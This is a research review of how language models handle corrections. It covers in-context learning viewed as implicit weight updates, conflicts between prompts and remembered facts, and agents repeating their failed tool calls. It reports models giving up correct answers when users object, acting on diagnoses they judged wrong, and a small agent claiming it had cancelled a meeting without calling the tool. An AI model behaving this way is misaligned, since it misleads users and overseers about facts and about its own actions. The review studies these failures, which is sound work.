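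Part of this gap arises because fine-tuning works badly with so few examples. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tuned the training settings on separate data and found much closer results between prompting and fine-tuning. On six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or adding seven, a small Qwen model averaged 89 per cent with 16 examples in its prompt and 87 to 88 per cent after fine-tuning on them. But when the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned versions gave the same wrong answer only 13 to 18 per cent of the time. This suggests the two methods can reach similar accuracy without learning the same thing.

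Shen and colleagues tested the strong claim that the equivalence holds for every pretrained model and every task, and they concede that a weaker claim might hold. They could also test only a few guesses about which part of the model the hidden gradient descent would update. Their results are evidence against the idea that a language model reading examples does what ordinary fine-tuning does, but not against every hidden learning algorithm.

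### An exact identity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a claim that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Take one position in the text. Let a be the vector that attention passes to the feed-forward layer when the context is missing, a′ the vector it passes when the context is there, and W the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. They look for a change ΔW that makes up for the missing context:

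(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = W(a′ − a). Many matrices satisfy this, and the one with the smallest entries overall (by the sum of their squares) is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying by a confirms this. The product aᵀa equals ‖a‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves W(a′ − a). The only condition is that a isn't zero.

Suppose W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row, with a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1).

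1. With the context, the layer computes Wa′ = (3, 1). Without it, the layer computes Wa = (1, 0).
2. The context has added a′ − a = (0, 1), which W turns into (2, 1).
3. Multiplying (2, 1) by aᵀ/‖a‖², which is the row (1, 0), gives ΔW = [[2, 0], [1, 0]].
4. The changed matrix is W + ΔW = [[3, 2], [1, 1]]. Applied to a, it gives (3, 1), the same result as with the context.

The update has *rank one*, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here (2, 1). It has no effect on inputs at right angles to a. Suppose that at the next position the vector without context is (0, 1) and the vector with it is again (1, 1). The layer should again produce (3, 1), but the first position's update does not change the result for (0, 1), so the layer produces (2, 1), as it would with the original W. This position requires a different update, [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. The update therefore differs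 from token to token, and if the correction is no longer in the context, a′ equals a and the update is zero.

#### Skip connections and real models

In a real transformer, the output of attention also goes directly into the residual stream through a *skip connection*, bypassing the feed-forward layer. A change to W can't reproduce this part of the context's effect, so Dherin and colleagues add a second patch, which increases the layer's final bias (a vector that it adds to every output) by a′ − a. This resembles adding a function vector to the residual stream, as Todd and colleagues did.

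Their version of the skip connection differs slightly from the standard design, in which the feed-forward layer also receives the original input to the attention layer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) corrects this and extends the result to every position and layer. Many current models have no biases, so *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) puts the second patch elsewhere for these models, for example in a scaling vector in Gemma or in the layer's output matrix in Llama.

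Dherin and colleagues ran all their experiments on linear regression. In a 10-layer transformer, the patched model without context matched the original with context to about one part in a million. Goldwaser and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, asking Gemma 3 1B for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and computed new patches for every token. At full numerical precision, the patched model chose all the same tokens as the original with the prompt. At the lower precision common in practice, it agreed on 87.5 per cent of them, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100 per cent.

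These tests confirm that the algebra holds despite rounding errors. They couldn't have shown that the model learns by updating weights, because computing each patch requires a′, which is available only after running the model on the full context. Goldwaser and colleagues warn that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

#### The return of gradient descent

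Dherin and colleagues also show that as a model reads the context token by token, the sequence of patches has the form of gradient descent. That form alone means little, because any series of changes G₁, G₂, … to a matrix is gradient descent on an error function defined to have gradient −Gᵢ at step i. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the result is interesting because the gradient measures how much each new token alters the output of attention.

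The description is more informative when the error function relates to the task. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, the patches become a step of gradient descent on the regression error, as in the 2022 constructions. Dherin and colleagues also fine-tuned a trained regression transformer on the same examples it read in context, and the resulting weight changes pointed in directions similar to those of the patches. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) derive a related correspondence for prompts that contain a model's earlier answers with scores, which are closer to a user's feedback. This correspondence is also exact only under simplifying conditions.

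### Whether either version predicts when a correction works

For the user who wants the day first in dates, the model's attention heads may pick up the rule strongly enough to produce "4 March", and the patch then reproduces "4 March". If they pick it up too weakly, the patch reproduces "March 4". If they don't pick it up at all, a′ equals a and the patch is zero. The identity holds in all three cases, and even in an untrained network with random weights, so it can't predict which case will occur.

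The overall size of the patch, ‖W(a′ − a)‖ / ‖a‖, measures how much the context changes what the feed-forward layer computes at that position. Researchers could test whether patches are larger or point in a different direction when a correction succeeds. Neither Dherin's team nor Goldwaser's made that comparison.

The hypothesis that models run gradient descent is easier to prove wrong, and so more useful. In the regression formula, the change is proportional to the error, so a surprising example should teach the model more than one it predicted well. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes an argument by Zhou and colleagues that in-context learning is driven by errors. Their evidence is *structural priming* in language models, the tendency to reuse the sentence structure of an earlier sentence. If they are right, a date in the new format should shift the model more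 when it had strongly expected the old format. But the Bayesian account makes much the same prediction, because an example that is very unlikely under the old pattern is stronger evidence against that pattern.

### Making the temporary change permanent

If reading a correction is equivalent to changing the weights, it might seem possible to save the change and delete the correction. The difficulty is that there is a different change for each token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, fitted a single patch that approximates the individual ones across many example texts, and tested it on Gemma 3 1B:

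| Accuracy (%) | Instruction in the context | Fixed patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translating French words into English | 97 | 93 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79 | 48 |
| Looking up entries in an invented dictionary of 32 | 100 | 91 |

One patch is therefore a good substitute for some instructions. But accuracy on the invented dictionaries dropped considerably when a question used a different template from the texts that Mazzawi and colleagues used to compute the patch.

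Skianis and Likas got a much worse result from a simpler fixed patch based on Dherin and colleagues' formula. It averaged 13 per cent on their six tasks, against 89 per cent for examples in the prompt. They adjusted only the patch's layer and strength, so a better method might do more. They also had leading models edit the small model's weights directly. The finished edits by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 88.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 13 per cent when the prompt used a question-and-answer wording that the editor hadn't seen. With that wording, a rank-one update found by ordinary training fell to 48 per cent, while the model still scored 89 per cent with the examples in its context.

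Adaptation in context has an advantage here because the model works out the effect of the examples again for each new prompt. The adaptation also stays within one conversation, whereas a change to the weights applies everywhere. Some of the edits in this study interfered with unrelated tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon's edits reduced the small model's ability to learn other tasks from examples by 13 points on average. Changing the weights has the advantage that the change lasts after the context is gone.

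### Attention as regression at test time

McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on learning in context over a system's whole lifetime, treat attention itself as a learner. Each token gives a head a *key* and a *value*, and the current position gives it a *query*. The keys and values act as training examples, from which the head has to estimate what value belongs to the query. Standard attention does this with a weighted average, in which d is the length of the key vectors:

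output = Σ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

When queries and keys all have length one, softmax attention is a classical statistical method called Nadaraya–Watson regression. With the earlier examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a query of 3, the scores are 3 and 6, so the second example gets about 95 per cent of the weight and the output is about 3.9. The output is a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it can never exceed 4, whereas the linear attention in the 2022 constructions could extend the pattern to 6. A full model can still extrapolate, since it has many heads and feed-forward layers.

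This kind of regression keeps every example instead of summarising them. The software stores the key and value of each token, so memory use and the time needed to process each new token grow with the length of the context. Dropping old tokens limits both but can destroy information. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a sequence that sets x to 5, y to x + 5, x to 3 and z to y + x. A model needs all four steps to work out that z is 13. Similarly, a system that drops the message containing a user's correction cannot recover the rule.

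They argue that an agent running for months or years therefore needs *parametric* attention, which compresses what it reads into a fixed number of adjustable values, θ. In the versions they favour, the model updates these values by gradient descent as it reads:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − β ∇L(θₜ₋₁, kₜ, vₜ)

Here β is the step size, and the error L measures how badly the current values predict vₜ from kₜ. In such a model, reading the context literally changes a set of weights. The change can outlast the tokens that caused it, so the model could keep a correction without storing its text.

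Parametric attention can also lose a correction, because its fixed number of values can hold only so much. McDermott and colleagues note that in linear versions new updates can overwrite old ones. They also acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested these designs in models with up to about 8 billion parameters. An ordinary transformer can keep notes and look them up instead, but McDermott and colleagues argue that an agent can't reread a lifetime of notes before every action, and that notes don't turn experience into a general skill. Their argument is stronger for skills than for conventions like a date format, which fits in one line that a model can reread every time.

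## When the correction concerns a remembered fact

Putting the day first in dates changes only how the model writes the information, but a user who corrects a fact is asking the model to use different information, which may contradict what it remembers. If a user writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo and then asks which country it is in, the context supports "Japan" and the model's parametric knowledge supports "France". The model's answer depends on how the network combines the two, and whether that answer is good depends on whether the user is right.

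### How the context can switch off recall

Researchers describe the recall of a fact as a two-step process. First, at the tokens that name a person or thing, feed-forward layers in the early and middle parts of the network add information about it learned in training to the residual stream. Then, at the position where the answer begins, attention heads pick out the detail needed to answer the question. But attention heads can also bring in information about the same person or thing from the context.

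In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied this competition in seven open models that read both text and pictures. Each prompt contained a false statement about a celebrity, a building or a work of art, followed by a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. The team used only cases in which the model could identify the subject and answer correctly without the false statement. The table covers the three models whose internals they went on to examine.

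| Trained answers despite a false statement (%) | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, country of a building | 2 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B, artist of a work | 6 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, country of a building | 22 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, artist of a work | 4 | 52 |
| Ministral 3 8B, country of a building | 89 | 99 |
| Ministral 3 8B, artist of a work | 26 | 75 |

The difference between names and pictures isn't universal. It almost disappeared for the birth years of celebrities, and Gemma 3 27B showed little of it in any category. But where it was large, it gave the team a way to find out what makes a model accept the context. They measured each model's preference as

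M = log P(trained answer) − log P(answer in the context)

They first switched off the feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. For pictured subjects, M fell considerably, so these layers had been supporting the trained answer. For named subjects, M changed much less. Either the layers retrieve less information about a named subject to begin with, or something in the context stops them from retrieving that information.

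To decide between these explanations, Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens to the false statement, while the rest of the prompt could still attend to it. With named subjects, M rose sharply towards the trained answer. When they repeated the test with the feed-forward layers' outputs restored from the normal run, most of the rise disappeared. Attention to the statement therefore works largely by keeping the feed-forward layers from adding the remembered fact.

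A model needs more layers to identify a subject from a picture than from a name, so it seems to detect the conflict too late to stop the recall. When the researchers inserted a picture's vectors from a later layer into the first layer, the share of trained answers fell to nearly the level for named subjects. Written reasoning was less reliable. In Ministral, it lowered the share of trained answers by about 29 points for both names and pictures, which left the gap between them at 31 points.

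This differs from what Ye and colleagues found with false sums, where the early layers seemed to produce the ordinary answer and late heads then changed it. A statement about a named subject can apparently prevent the remembered answer from forming. It doesn't always do so, since Ministral usually gave the country it had learned for a building even when the prompt named the building. The prompts presented the falsehood as background information, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user objects to an answer.

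### Heads that suppress copying, true or false

Several studies had identified other attention heads that favour a remembered fact over a false statement in the prompt, which raised the possibility that these heads detect false statements. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B with prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Both models could complete the last sentence correctly when it stood alone.

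After the false statement, GPT-2 gave the true answer in only 412 of 10,000 cases. Campregher and colleagues then multiplied the attention that two of the heads paid to the false word:

| Attention to the false word | True answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 412 |
| × 5 | 5,032 |
| × 10 | 5,274 |
| × 100 | 70 |

More attention to "Indonesian" made the model less likely to repeat it, until the model began to break down and produce other words. The heads could have been suppressing either falsehoods or copying of any kind, so the team replaced the false statements with true ones. Heads that suppressed only falsehoods should not have interfered with true answers, but when the heads' attention was ten times stronger, both models gave the true answer less than 70 per cent of the time, and Pythia's wrong answers were mostly words like "the" and "also". The heads evidently suppress copying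 in general, the opposite of what induction heads do.

The outcome also depended on the prompt's wording and subject. GPT-2 gave the true answer about five times as often when the false statement had a different sentence structure ("Consider Australia. Its…"), even with no change to the heads. One head in Pythia favoured the false word in questions about places and the true word in questions about languages. So neither model seems to have a component that checks statements against facts learned in training and rejects false ones. Both are old models without post-training, and newer ones may have learned something closer to such a check.

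### Why studies disagree about which source wins

Published measurements of how often models follow the context over their training are hard to reconcile. In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, models kept their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time when a document contradicted it. In a 2024 study by Jian Xie and colleagues (not the team behind the Bayesian account), models adopted the document's answer about 96 per cent of the time.

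*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that such studies put models in three different situations. In *single-source updating*, the model reads a document and answers, and nothing prompts it to state what it remembers, so the quality of the document should matter most. In *competitive integration*, the model has already answered from memory when it sees the contradiction, so how well it knows the fact should matter most. In *task-appropriate selection*, the instruction tells the model which source to use.

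Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The questions were divided into three groups by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. Each false statement was a single confident sentence. The table shows how often the models adopted these statements for the least and most viewed subjects. The last column comes from a separate test of 100 questions covering all levels of popularity, and it leaves out answers that matched neither source.

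| False answers adopted (%) | Statement alone, obscure | Statement alone, famous | After the model's own answer, obscure | After the model's own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 72 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 | 94 | 64 | 43 | 71 |

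When given the statement without having first given their own answer, four of the five models accepted it nearly every time, whether or not the subject was famous. When a model had already answered, fame made a clear difference for every model except Gemini. For Claude, the odds of switching to the false answer were about one sixth as high when the subject had 100 times as many page views (e^(−0.391 × ln 100) ≈ 0.17).

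The Bayesian account predicts this pattern, because a fact that appears often in training has a stronger prior and takes more evidence to overturn. It can also explain why a fact's fame seems not to matter when the statement comes alone. Odds of 1,000 to 1 and 100 to 1 are probabilities of 99.9 and 99 per cent, so a tenfold difference would hardly show in the first two columns.

The instruction had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, the models almost always gave its answer. When instructed to use their own knowledge, with the same false sentence still present, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini adopted the false answer at most 12 per cent of the time. Gemini can therefore resist a false statement, but it doesn't do so unless told to. The two open-weight models, Llama and DeepSeek, were much less reliable at following the instruction to use their own knowledge.

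The experiment doesn't completely separate the three situations. When the statement followed the model's own answer, the user's message also warned that a new source disagreed, but the statement alone came without this warning. In another version, a single message reminded the model of its answer without giving the warning, and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent after a real earlier reply and the warning. The difference could come from either the real reply or the warning. The instruction to use its own knowledge also told the model that the document might contain errors.

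Answering from memory, without any document, the models got between 40 and 62 per cent of the questions right, so they often exchanged one wrong answer for another. In the single-message version, Llama adopted the false statement for 57 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly and 83 per cent of those it had answered wrongly. The other four models showed no significant difference between the two groups.

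Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between the two older studies to the quality of their documents. Longpre and colleagues replaced names in existing passages, whose other details still fitted the original name, while Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's experiment doesn't test it because it didn't vary the quality of the statements. The two studies also used different models, and their figures measure different things, since a model that abandons its original answer may not adopt the document's.

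A user's correction usually resembles the second situation because it comes after the model has answered. The results suggest that even fairly recent models would accept a plain false sentence about a well-known fact more often than not.

### A model that would not believe the date

Models sometimes reject true corrections. In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The model responded by accusing Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only when it could look it up.

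The model's training data didn't justify its confidence that the year was still 2024. The data could show that the year had once been 2024, but people use a model for months or years after its data ends. A model that accounted for this gap would predict that the current year was later than the last one in its data, and a user who said it was 2025 would confirm that prediction. The search may have succeeded where Karpathy had failed because it added evidence that didn't depend on his word.

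Nobody has established why Gemini 3 was so suspicious. One commenter on the forum post *Gemini's hypothetical present* wondered whether it was a side effect of training against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text to take control of a model, often by convincing it of something strange about its situation. The incident is a single anecdote and can't show how often this happens. By contrast, of the five models Jeripity Venkata tested, the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most willing to abandon its own answers about famous subjects.

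### False corrections that models accept

The opposite error is to give up a correct answer because a user disagrees. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. It covered up to 33 models and 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that the models answered 90 per cent of neutral questions correctly.

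Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), citing University College London, describes an experiment that repeatedly challenged 15 models after they had answered correctly. It reports that every model eventually adopted the user's error on at least one answer, though not necessarily on all of them.

A University of Arizona study of seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also used long conversations with repeated false statements. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics, which agrees with Jeripity Venkata's results for most models. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a conversation, so a user who asked only once could have received either answer. However, four of the seven corrected all their errors when given a second chance, so some willingness to reconsider is useful.

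It is hard for a model to reconsider wrong answers without giving up right ones. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested five models on both. They gave each model about 2,500 maths problems that had an answer and 2,600 that didn't. After the model replied, they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether its specific answer was correct, or suggested a different number ("Shouldn't it be 36?"). The ranges in the table cover all three kinds of objection, but only the problems that had an answer.

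| After an objection (%) | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100 | about 5–10 |
| Phi-4 | 97–100 | about 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 12–24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 57–69 | 62–70 |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned between 31 and 43 per cent of its correct answers. Because it had initially solved 95 per cent of these problems, it would lose at least 290 correct answers per 1,000 problems and gain at most 35. Claude seems to do best here, although its correction rate is based on only about 50 wrong answers.

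Claude was much more easily swayed on problems with no answer. When the user suggested 36, it gave that answer 1,127 times. The same suggestion had almost no effect on GPT-4o. How readily a model accepts a suggestion therefore depends on the question as well as the model. Maths problems test calculation rather than memory, so these rates may not apply to remembered facts.

A model may even act on a claim that it can tell is wrong. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on repairing 538 faulty Python programs. In one condition, the models received a plausible, human-written diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code. When asked separately whether this diagnosis was correct, the models overwhelmingly said it wasn't. But they repaired fewer programs with the wrong diagnosis than with a correct one,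 and the three open-weight models did worse with it than with no diagnosis.

Lepori and colleagues found that models can form a representation of a hidden layout and then fail to use it, and something similar may happen here. A simpler explanation is that one prompt had the model judge the diagnosis, while the other presented it as an instruction. If so, a model might resist more false corrections if it had to assess each one before acting on it. Jaiswal and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning, so the models had little opportunity to do this unprompted.

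### Which corrections a model should adopt

Users can decide which conventions to use, but not what is true. When a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that is evidence about what the user believes and only indirectly about Australia.

Developers draw roughly this line. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI treated style and format as defaults that users can change, but told the assistant not to change its position on factual matters merely to agree with the user. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and to assert only what it believes to be true, even when the user would prefer to hear something else. If the climate results are accurate, current models don't reliably meet either company's standard.

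Neither standard tells a model to ignore factual corrections, which are often right. How much an objection should count depends on how often the model is wrong about such questions and how well users can tell. If e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, h the chance that a user objects to a wrong answer, and f the chance that a user objects to a right one, then

P(answer is wrong | user objects) = e·h / [e·h + (1 − e)·f]

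Suppose users object to 60 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time on a topic, an answer that a user objects to has only a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the model is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the chance is 89 per cent. The model should recheck its answer in the first case and will usually have to revise it in the second, though the user's alternative may also be wrong.

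Repeating an objection without a new reason adds little evidence, because each repetition comes from the same belief. A model that rejects the objection the first time but accepts it the fifth has treated the repetitions as independent evidence. A reason, a source or an error message gives the model something new to examine. When a model can look something up, as Gemini 3 eventually could, it often doesn't have to choose between its memory and the user's word.

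#### Changed software

Many corrections fall between conventions and plain facts. Suppose a model writes code that calls a function by its old name, and the user says that the latest version of the library has renamed it. This is a factual claim, but the model has little reason to trust its own memory, because the change may have come after its training data ended. The user may also have the error message on the screen. So the model should normally accept the correction and, if it can, check it by running the code or reading the current documentation. Otherwise, it can use the new name and mention that it is relying on the user for it.

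The user decides which version of a library a project uses. A user who says "we're staying on version 2" is setting a convention, and the model should use version 2's functions even if its training data covered a newer version.

The wrong diagnoses in Jaiswal and colleagues' experiment also combine a decision about which line to change with a claim that this line causes the bug. The user can make that decision, but the claim is still false. If the model silently changes the line, the program stays broken, and if it silently changes something else, it overrules the user. It can avoid both problems by saying where it thinks the bug is before it edits the code.

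#### Fictional premises

A user writing a novel might say, "In this story, Sydney is the capital of Australia." The user is setting a convention for the story, not claiming that this is true, so the model should keep the parliament in Sydney until the story ends. The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution apply only to sincere assertions, so role-play the user has set up doesn't count as lying.

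Models seem able to make this distinction when the prompt states it explicitly. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, at least the three closed models went from almost always accepting a false sentence to often rejecting it when only the instruction changed. Real conversations seldom contain such a clear instruction. Halfway through the novel, the user may ask which city to fly to for an appointment at the Australian parliament. The premise is still in the context and the user hasn't withdrawn it, so the model has to infer from the question alone that the answer is now Canberra.

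## Why text already in the conversation brings the old pattern back

When a user corrects a model, the faulty reply stays in the context. If the model treats that reply as another example of the old pattern, the correction has to overcome both the reply and the training prior.

In the earlier calculation with dates, an instruction alone gave the new format a probability of 95 per cent. If the first itinerary contains three dates in the old format, and each one triples the odds against the new format, that probability falls to 43 per cent. With six such dates, it falls to 3 per cent.

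However, this calculation treats the old dates as ordinary examples. A good reader would stop counting them as evidence for the old format once the user had objected to them, but a model may not.

### Measuring what a recorded failure does

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this with small models acting as agents. An agent writes a call to a tool, for example to create a calendar event. If the call fails, the harness usually adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. The error message works like a correction, except that it comes from a program and is reliably right.

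Gumaan defines the *corrective gain* of this record as

G = log P(failed call | context before the attempt) − log P(failed call | context with the call and its error message)

The record has made the model less likely to write the same call again if G is positive, and more likely if G is negative.

The record puts the text of the call in the context and also reports that the call failed. To separate the two effects, Gumaan used a third context in which a neutral message, "Call recorded", follows the call:

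copying term = log P(failed call | call and neutral message) − log P(failed call | before the attempt)

meaning term = log P(failed call | call and error message) − log P(failed call | call and neutral message)

The two terms add up to −G. Suppose a model assigns a call a probability of 1 per cent before the attempt, 15 per cent after the neutral message and 20 per cent after the error message. With natural logarithms, the copying term is 2.7, the meaning term is 0.3 and G is −3.0. If the error message had instead cut the probability from 15 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the meaning term would be −5.0 and G would be 2.3, so the feedback would have worked despite the copying.

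Gumaan tested six post-trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with 12 tools. Gumaan made the failed tool calls by applying fixed edits to correct ones, such as leaving out an argument or writing a date in the wrong format, so the kinds of mistake were the same for every model. The last two columns of the table show the probability of the failed call when the only options are that call, the correct one and two other wrong ones.

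| Model | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Average | 14.5 | 2.8 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

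Recording the failure made every model more likely to repeat the call. G, summed over every token in the call, averaged −17.4. Per token it was −1.03, which means each token became about 2.8 times as probable (e^1.03 ≈ 2.8), though Gumaan describes this as a rise in odds. When the software always picked the most likely token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in an average of 19 per cent of cases after the failure and never before it. The rate after the failure varied widely, from zero for two of the six models to more than 40 per cent for two others.

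Copying accounts for 83 per cent of the effect. The meaning term should have been strongly negative, but on these tasks it was slightly positive, perhaps because an error message often mentions the tool and the argument again. Gumaan also tried a false message saying the call had succeeded. Only the smallest model was less likely to repeat a call after an error message than after this false report of success.

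The models did respond a little to errors. When Gumaan gave three of them faulty Python programs with the interpreter's real error messages, the meaning term was slightly negative, as it should be. But copying was much stronger, so the models still became more likely to repeat the faulty program, again by about one unit of log-probability per token.

The record in the context made both calls more likely, but the correct call gained 4.3 on the log scale while the failed call gained 17.4, so the model's preference moved towards the mistake. A general increase for all similar calls would have done no harm if the correct call had gained as much as the failed one.

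### More copies and better explanations

Gumaan varied the error message for two of the models, SmolLM2 135M and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Shortening it to the name of the error, or lengthening it with a hint about the right argument, made no measurable difference to the probability of a repeat. But when the message quoted the failed call, so that the context contained it twice, the log-probability of a repeat rose by a further 0.7.

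The first failure of the call added about 19, the second added 3.3, and the third added about 0.7. Bigelow and colleagues' formula allows for such diminishing returns, but they also have a simpler reason here. Because a probability can't exceed one, a call that the model is already likely to write can't become much more likely.

If the same is true of conversations, a user who gets the old format again may gain little by objecting in more detail, and the second faulty reply adds another copy of the pattern. This is an extrapolation, because Gumaan measured only exact calls. Induction heads can copy those token by token, but repeating a date format means continuing a looser pattern.

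### Replacing, forbidding or deleting the failed call

If the harm comes from the text of the call, removing that text should help more than explaining the error. Gumaan replaced the call and its error message with a short description, such as a note that an attempt to create an event had failed because of a badly formatted argument. This removed 76 per cent of the effect across the six models. The failed call was still more likely than before the attempt, but the models almost never reproduced it exactly. In the two models Gumaan examined more closely, a note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from the diagnosis.

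Gumaan then had Qwen2.5 0.5B work on 24 tasks by itself, with up to six steps for each. A run counted as ending in a loop if the model used all its steps and had repeated an action.

| After a failed call (%) | Failures that repeat an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 24 | 17 | 58 |
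| Replace them with a description | 16 | 8 | 33 |
| Keep both but block exact repeats in the software | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80 | 67 | 33 |

Deleting the failed attempt made repetition much worse. It restored the context that had produced the mistake, and because the software always picked the most likely token, the same context led to the same call. Random sampling would make an identical call less likely. Deleting a faulty reply but keeping the user's correction would be a different test, because the correction would change the context.

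Telling the model not to repeat a failed call had no measurable effect on the call's probability in the fixed test. When the model worked by itself, the estimated change in the repeat rate ranged from a drop of 44 points to a rise of 12, so the instruction could have helped substantially. It also raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, for reasons Gumaan couldn't identify. Gumaan suggests that a prohibition fails when it has to name what it forbids, but this instruction mentioned only failed calls in general, and the specific call was in the context because the model had already written it.

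None of the remedies that clearly reduced repetition led to more solved tasks. The model often failed in other ways, for instance by writing that it had cancelled a meeting when it had not called the tool to do so. The test covered only 24 tasks and one very small model, so the results are better evidence about repetition than about which remedy an agent should use.

### Whether larger models do the same

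Within the SmolLM2 family, the copying term fell from 21.7 in the smallest model to 11.7 in the largest, while the meaning term stayed about the same. The larger models copied less but made no better use of the error message. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero harm at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan rejects the figure as a prediction. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of corrective gain in a frontier model.

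Other experiments do show that earlier mistakes affect large models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. To test the effect of past mistakes, the team wrote the model's earlier answers themselves and varied how many were wrong.

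At the hundredth turn, models made more mistakes when more of the earlier answers were wrong. An answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn didn't count as a new mistake. Only the share of errors changed, so the length of the conversation can't explain the difference. Even very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at that turn with an error-free history, got worse as errors were added.

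Using a larger model therefore didn't fix the problem in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, whereas Gumaan found that it reduced copying. The two experiments measured different things. Sinha and colleagues checked whether a model made any new mistake, not whether it repeated a particular one, and nothing in the conversation marked the old answers as wrong.

Reasoning did fix the problem in Qwen3, whose thinking versions were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when all of them were right. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so the models may have calculated each sum afresh. Training that rewards correct answers may also make a model less likely to simply continue the text it is given. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier turns helped, while prompting them to check their answers helped only partly.

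A model can recalculate a sum without looking at its earlier answers, but it can't work out a user's convention that way. It has to find the rule in the same context that contains the faulty replies. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test something closer to this situation with recent coding agents. They had agents add a feature to existing software, where the agents could, for example, make an identifier either a number or a string of text. Both choices passed the tests.

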